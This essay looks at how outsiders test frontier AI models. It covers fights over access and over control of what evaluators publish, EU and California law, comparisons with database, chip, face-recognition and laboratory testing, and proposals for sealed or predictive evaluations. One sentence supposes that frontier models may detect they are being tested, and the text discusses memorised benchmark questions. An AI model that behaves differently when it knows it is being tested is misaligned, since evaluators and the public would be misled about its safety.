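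The report relies on unnamed sources, and it describes a request to wait rather than a permanent ban. Once the models were on sale, the institute could use the public versions like any other customer. But it would have lost the chance to find a serious problem while the company could still fix it or postpone the launch. The US government may have had good security reasons for wanting to see the models first, but it could have tested them at the same time as the British, unless it worried about what the British would learn.

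### Permission to publish

A tester with full access to a model may still be unable to publish what it found. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks.

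The talks were mainly about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and see far more than a customer does. The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. That ban could protect secrets without changing any individual finding, but it would make companies harder to compare because the same team could not examine both at once.

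*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say so when the cuts were large. Reuters's sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but one source thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

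The limit OpenAI describes is reasonable, if the company follows it. Testers can report how often a model helped with an attack without revealing how OpenAI built the model, and readers who see a note about large cuts know that something is missing. Anthropic's right to approve reports from new firms is harder to defend. A new firm may well make mistakes, but Anthropic could correct them by publishing a reply.

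A company's right to approve evaluators' reports can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, and many evaluators each test it on 100 random cases. Their results will have a standard error of three percentage points. If the company approves only results below 10%, the published failure rates will average about 7.6%, and readers will think the model is safer than it is. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has chosen among reports in this way. Outsiders could rule it out more easily if evaluators announced each test before they began.

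Some information is both a trade secret and important for safety. Details of how a safeguard works could help a rival copy it, but readers may need them to understand why it failed. A person with knowledge of earlier evaluations told Reuters that this overlap could lead to arguments and to cuts in evaluators' reports. Neutral outsiders could settle such arguments, but at present the companies choose their own evaluators. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, a British AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty may do excellent work, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to accept cuts it should resist.

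### What the law requires

The European Commission has the strongest legal power to test models. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or when the company's documents are not enough to show whether the company has complied with the law. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

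The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict the sale of a model in the EU. If a company will not accept the terms of a voluntary tester such as ARC Prize, the tester can only leave a row blank.

However, this power does not create a shared measure. The Act does not require the Commission to test every leading model or to give them all the same questions. Officials have to protect trade secrets, so the public may never see the scores. The Act also does not give private trackers or the UK's institute any right to use a model. If ARC Prize and a company disagree about retention or settings, they still have to settle it themselves.

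The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can make exceptions, for example if a new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code makes outside testing more likely, but the company still has to arrange it.

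EU law applies less clearly to models that a company keeps to itself. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its introductory text also excludes models used for purely internal work that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. But the same passage says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Anthropic could argue that a model it used only for mathematical research was exempt, while the Commission could argue that such a capable model posed a systemic risk.

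California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess its catastrophic risks, but they can comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved. California may therefore receive a company's own summary of the risks of a model like the one behind the 3SUM proof, but the law does not require the company to let anyone else test it.

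## Which arrangements have kept leading companies in a shared test?

AI companies can still largely choose whether outsiders test their best models, and on what terms. Database vendors, AI chip makers, face recognition companies and medical laboratories also have a lot to lose from a bad result, but many take part in shared tests.

### Databases: from a ban to a council

In 1983 researchers at the University of Wisconsin published a benchmark that compared the speed of commercial database programs. In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt, one of the researchers, says he thinks it became popular mainly because it named the products. Vendors that looked slow had to improve their software and publish new figures, and the large differences between products gradually disappeared. One company's chief executive repeatedly complained to the head of DeWitt's department. To avoid another fight, DeWitt's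 group tested only one system in each of its next two benchmarks. Vendors ignored both, and DeWitt later called this caution a mistake.

Oracle responded to the Wisconsin results by forbidding customers to publish benchmarks of its software, according to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021). Databricks competes with Oracle, but Dyck's *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (2002) also traces this "DeWitt clause" to DeWitt's work. By 2008 every major database vendor except IBM required permission to publish results, according to DeWitt and Levine's *Not just correct, but correct and fast*. Databricks has since dropped its own clause, but Oracle's developer licence forbids disclosing results without the company's consent. Customers can still run their own tests, but because they can't share the results, each buyer has to start again.

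That left the vendors as the main source of published figures. In 1985 the database researcher Jim Gray persuaded several of them to supply results for a test that imitated bank withdrawals, by promising not to name their products. The fastest system, which he called "Lean and Mean", handled 400 transactions a second, and the slowest, "Funny", handled one. Gray's rules required a bigger database for a higher claimed speed, so that vendors could not shrink the data to fit in fast memory. A vendor claiming 100 transactions a second needed a database of 10 million accounts, and one claiming 1,000 needed 100 million. But nobody enforced the rules, and vendors often skipped the ones that slowed their systems down.

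In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin convinced eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) describes how it worked. Companies ran the tests themselves, but had to publish a full report on the set-up and its total cost. Anyone could challenge a result. A technical board investigated each challenge, and the member companies then voted on whether to remove the result from the list. By 1994, 33 companies were publishing results.

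The Council had to strengthen its rules after a consulting firm accused Oracle in 1993 of adding a feature to its database only to raise its score. Oracle replied, with some justification, that no rule forbade this. The Council never decided whether the accusation was true, but it banned such "benchmark specials" and required a certified auditor to approve every result before publication. Oracle had withdrawn all its results on the test by October 1994 but remained a member.

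*Database benchmarks* (Szárnyas, 2026) describes one of the auditors' checks, in which they replace the names of the tables and columns in a query with meaningless strings. A program that has stored a special plan for the familiar query will no longer recognise it, while a program that works out how to answer it will be just as fast. AI testers could check for memorised questions in the same way, though rewording a question may also change how hard it is for a language model.

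The Council also acted against powerful members. In 2000 it removed a record result that Microsoft had advertised for five months (Webster, 2000, *ComputerWorld*). In 2009 it reprimanded Oracle for breaking the Council's rules on using results in publicity.

Even so, the company being tested chooses and pays for the audit, and it doesn't have to publish a poor result. DeWitt and Levine write that customers almost never match the speeds vendors report, either because vendors tune their products for the test or because customers can't tune their own systems as well. The scores also exaggerated progress. The best result on the Council's first test rose 111-fold, and Shanley attributes this partly to real improvements and partly to companies learning how to score well on the test. For about ten years, the main vendors focused on simple transactions and neglected complex queries, as critics of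 AI benchmarks would expect.

Taking part cost some companies hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and most of the big names eventually stopped entering the best-known test, TPC-C, the successor to the early bank tests. TPC (2026) lists five active results as of 23 September 2026: one from Alibaba, at about 2 billion transactions a minute, and four from TTA, a Korean organisation, the highest at 279,185. None used an Oracle or Microsoft database. Another TPC list shows more activity on a newer test of analytical queries, with entries from Alibaba Cloud and Dell in June 2026.

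Many vendors now use simpler tests. Szárnyas describes one, ClickBench, which covers more than 75 systems and takes less than 20 minutes to run on a fast system. But ClickHouse, which designed and maintains the test, sells one of the databases it compares. Shared ownership kept rival companies in a common test for years, but nothing obliged them to stay when it became too much trouble.

### AI chips: rivals check each other's work

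MLPerf is a set of speed tests for AI hardware that began in 2018. Many of the competing companies are members of MLCommons, the non-profit organisation that runs it. In the training tests, a company reports how long its machines take to train a given model to a set level of accuracy. In the "closed" division, everyone must use essentially the same model and method, so that differences in results come from the hardware and the software that drives it. An "open" division allows more freedom.

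Companies run the tests themselves and submit their code and records. Before MLCommons publishes the round's results, other entrants review these submissions, and they have the expertise and motive to find a rival's mistakes. This is cheaper than hiring outside experts, but an entrant may be less willing to object to a trick it also uses. Entrants also choose which tests to attempt, so a company can skip those on which its chips are slow.

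Nvidia and Google have entered MLPerf regularly, and good results help them sell chips or computing time. Other companies have stayed out for long periods. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, did not submit results for its leading AI chips until 2024. Cerebras, a smaller chipmaker, skipped the early rounds and said it preferred to spend the effort on its customers. That is plausible, since tuning a system for MLPerf takes skilled engineers a lot of time, but outsiders can't tell whether the real reason was fear of a poor result.

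### Face recognition: the software goes to the examiner

NIST, the US standards agency that ran the old speech tests, has tested face recognition software since 2000. Developers send it compiled programs, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. It tests them on large collections of police, visa and other photographs that the developers never see, and publishes the error rates under the developers' names. Entry is free, so a small company can enter as easily as a large one.

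NIST's tests let developers keep their methods secret. NIST also keeps its questions secret, so it can reuse them for years. Like the ImageNet organisers, it limits how often developers may submit. Government agencies and other buyers often ask for NIST results, so a company that stays out may lose sales.

NIST's tests have measured both progress and faults. In searches for people in a large collection of photographs, the best software of 2010 failed about 5% of the time, and the best of 2018 about 0.2%. A 2019 NIST report examined 189 programs from 99 developers and found that many wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often in some ethnic groups as in others. Few companies would have volunteered for that comparison, but NIST already had their software and could make the comparison without asking permission again.

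The main weakness is that a company may submit a different program from the one it sells. A firm that offers face recognition only as an online service would also have to prepare a separate version for NIST. The US government pays for the tests, so they depend on its priorities, as the speech tests did.

### Medical laboratories: a test required by law

A US law of 1988 requires laboratories that analyse patient samples to enrol in an approved testing programme, unless they do only the simplest tests. The programme sends each laboratory samples whose contents the laboratory does not know. For most of the substances the rules cover, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year and must get at least four right. If it fails two of three consecutive rounds, it can lose permission to offer that test. The laboratories pay for the programmes, but the government decides which programmes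 count, so they can't avoid a strict one altogether.

The standard is a minimum, so the test removes the worst performers without showing which laboratory is best. Suppose a laboratory gets each sample right with probability p, independently of the others. It passes a round with probability p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p). With p = 0.9, it has a 92% chance of passing each round and a 2% chance of failing at least two of the year's three. With p = 0.7, the chance of failing at least two is 46%. A laboratory that gets 30% of samples wrong therefore has a 54% chance of getting through the year, though it probably wouldn't get through several years.

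Laboratories must treat test samples like patient samples and may not send them to another laboratory for a second opinion. But staff usually know which samples are for the test and can take extra care with them. Frontier models could cause a similar problem if they detect that they are being tested.

### What brought the strong companies in

| Arrangement | Who runs the test | Main reason to take part | Who pays | Main weakness |
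|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database council | The vendor, with an auditor | Customers and a vote on the rules | Vendors | Vendors can stop entering |
| MLPerf | The chip company, with review by rivals | Customers and a say in the rules | Entrants and members | Entrants choose their tests |
| NIST face tests | NIST | Buyers ask for the result | US government | Submitted software may differ from the product |
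| Medical laboratories | The laboratory, on unknown samples | Required by law | Laboratories | Staff can recognise the test |

Buyers help keep companies in the test in three of the four cases. They put less pressure on frontier AI companies, because a customer can try a model before paying for it and may care little whether it was entered in a safety test. Governments and large companies could change this by asking for a particular test result in their contracts, as they do for face recognition.

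A say in the rules strongly attracts companies, but partly because it gives them influence over the test. Szárnyas also helped run a council for graph databases, which store networks of connected records. He says its members joined partly for "defensive reasons", since membership let them block changes that would put them at a disadvantage. Rivals may block each other's worst ideas, but they could all agree to avoid a test that would embarrass the whole industry.

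Only NIST and the laboratory programmes keep the answers from the people being tested. They are also the only two in which a government does the scoring or decides who may do it. The database council and MLPerf gave up some of that independence and in return could test expensive systems that no outsider had the money or skill to run.

### An authority owned by the companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US stockbrokers fund and a government agency supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis expected the industry to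 provide most of the money for talented staff and computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They had wanted federal supervision, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

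The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the companies' tentative name for it, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, but its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be among the first it assessed, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

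This plan most resembles the database council, which also began with a few rivals and later certified auditors. It could restore common rules, so that different companies' results on the same test would be comparable. Certified auditors could check which model and settings a company had used, which trackers often can't do. But database vendors entered because fast results helped them sell software. An AI company gains much less from passing a test of whether its model helps people make weapons, and a failure could delay a profitable release. To address this, the original proposal would eventually make the test compulsory, as testing is for medical laboratories. According to Lawfare, a true self-regulator differs from a voluntary club in having legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The September plan had no government oversight and no announced enforcement powers.

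It would not restore an independent scorer either. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for credit ratings of their own products before the 2008 financial crisis. They suggest that funders outside the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested", AI companies pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and public-interest organisations do the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally.

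That last condition is the most useful, because it would stop a company from leaving quietly after a bad result. It is also the one companies have most reason to resist, and a voluntary plan could not make them accept it.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, but the worry is reasonable, because a standard that costs millions of dollars to meet would hurt a small developer far more than Google. The database council was open to new members and published its results, which made it harder for the founders to shut others out. The new body could also admit new members and publish its results, but its founders had not decided who could join.

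Elon Musk proposed that rivals test each other's models, including those of Meta and several Chinese companies, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Each tester would want to find a competitor's faults, as MLPerf reviewers do. But MLPerf reviewers examine finished results under rules everyone has agreed to, whereas a rival free to choose its own tests could pick those on which its own model does best.

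### Sealed tests inside a developer's systems

Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to check what leading developers say about safety. This is partly because testers want to keep their questions secret and companies their models. NIST's solution is hard to copy, because a frontier model needs many expensive chips and its owner would be very reluctant to send it to anyone.

A sealed test would reverse NIST's arrangement by sending the questions to the model. The tester encrypts them and sends them to a protected area of the developer's own computers, where special hardware produces a signed record of which program is running. If the record matches the program both sides agreed on, the tester releases the key, the model answers the questions, and only the scores leave the protected area. This keeps the questions hidden from the developer without giving the tester a copy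 of the model.

This arrangement could have prevented the dispute between ARC Prize and Anthropic over storing test questions. It could also cover internal models that the public never uses, and let testers reuse questions to compare companies. The signed record could prove that two tests used the same model file, but it could not prove that customers get that file or that the developer chose fair settings.

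Sealing works best for short questions that a computer can mark. An agent that has to browse the web or work for two days needs a connection outside the protected area, and the questions could leak through it. Testers who can see only a score also can't read the model's reasoning. OpenAI found memorised solutions by reading models' reasoning, and ARC Prize noticed in the same way that Gemini knew the colours in its puzzles. Most importantly, the developer still has to agree to the test, and sealing eases its fear of a leak but not its fear of a bad score.

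### Predicting the scores instead

Stanford University's competition needs no agreement because AI companies do not have to enter. From September to November 2026, teams submitted programs that predict whether a given AI system answered a given question correctly. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* explains that the organisers score the predictions against recorded answers they have never released. The same model in two different harnesses counts as two systems, so a good program also has to account for how much the harness matters.

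If a team gives a probability p that the answer was correct, its penalty is (p − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Always guessing 0.5 gives 0.25. The score rewards teams for reporting their uncertainty honestly. If a system gets 70% of a certain kind of question right, a team that always says 0.7 will average 0.21, but one that always says 0.9 will average 0.25, no better than always guessing 0.5.

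All teams have the same deadline, and each submission is tested on a fresh sample of up to 1,000 recorded answers. The organisers may enter for comparison but can't appear in the final ranking. The top ten teams must publish their code.

The secrecy has one weak point, because a team's program may send requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek while it runs. If a request includes the text of a question, that question reaches a company whose models the data may cover. By the strict standard that Sculley and colleagues proposed, the question has then leaked, so the organisers could not safely use it to test those companies' later models.

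Accurate predictions would still let a tracker save money by running a new model on a few hundred well-chosen questions and estimating the rest. The tracker could also compare a company's self-reported score with the predicted one and look more closely if the two were far apart. But a surprising score might mean contamination, a better harness or a real advance, and only a new test could show which. The method also relies on data from systems already measured. For a secret model with no recorded answers, it would have little information beyond the company's name, the date and the settings, and it would be most likely to go wrong when the model was unlike anything before it.
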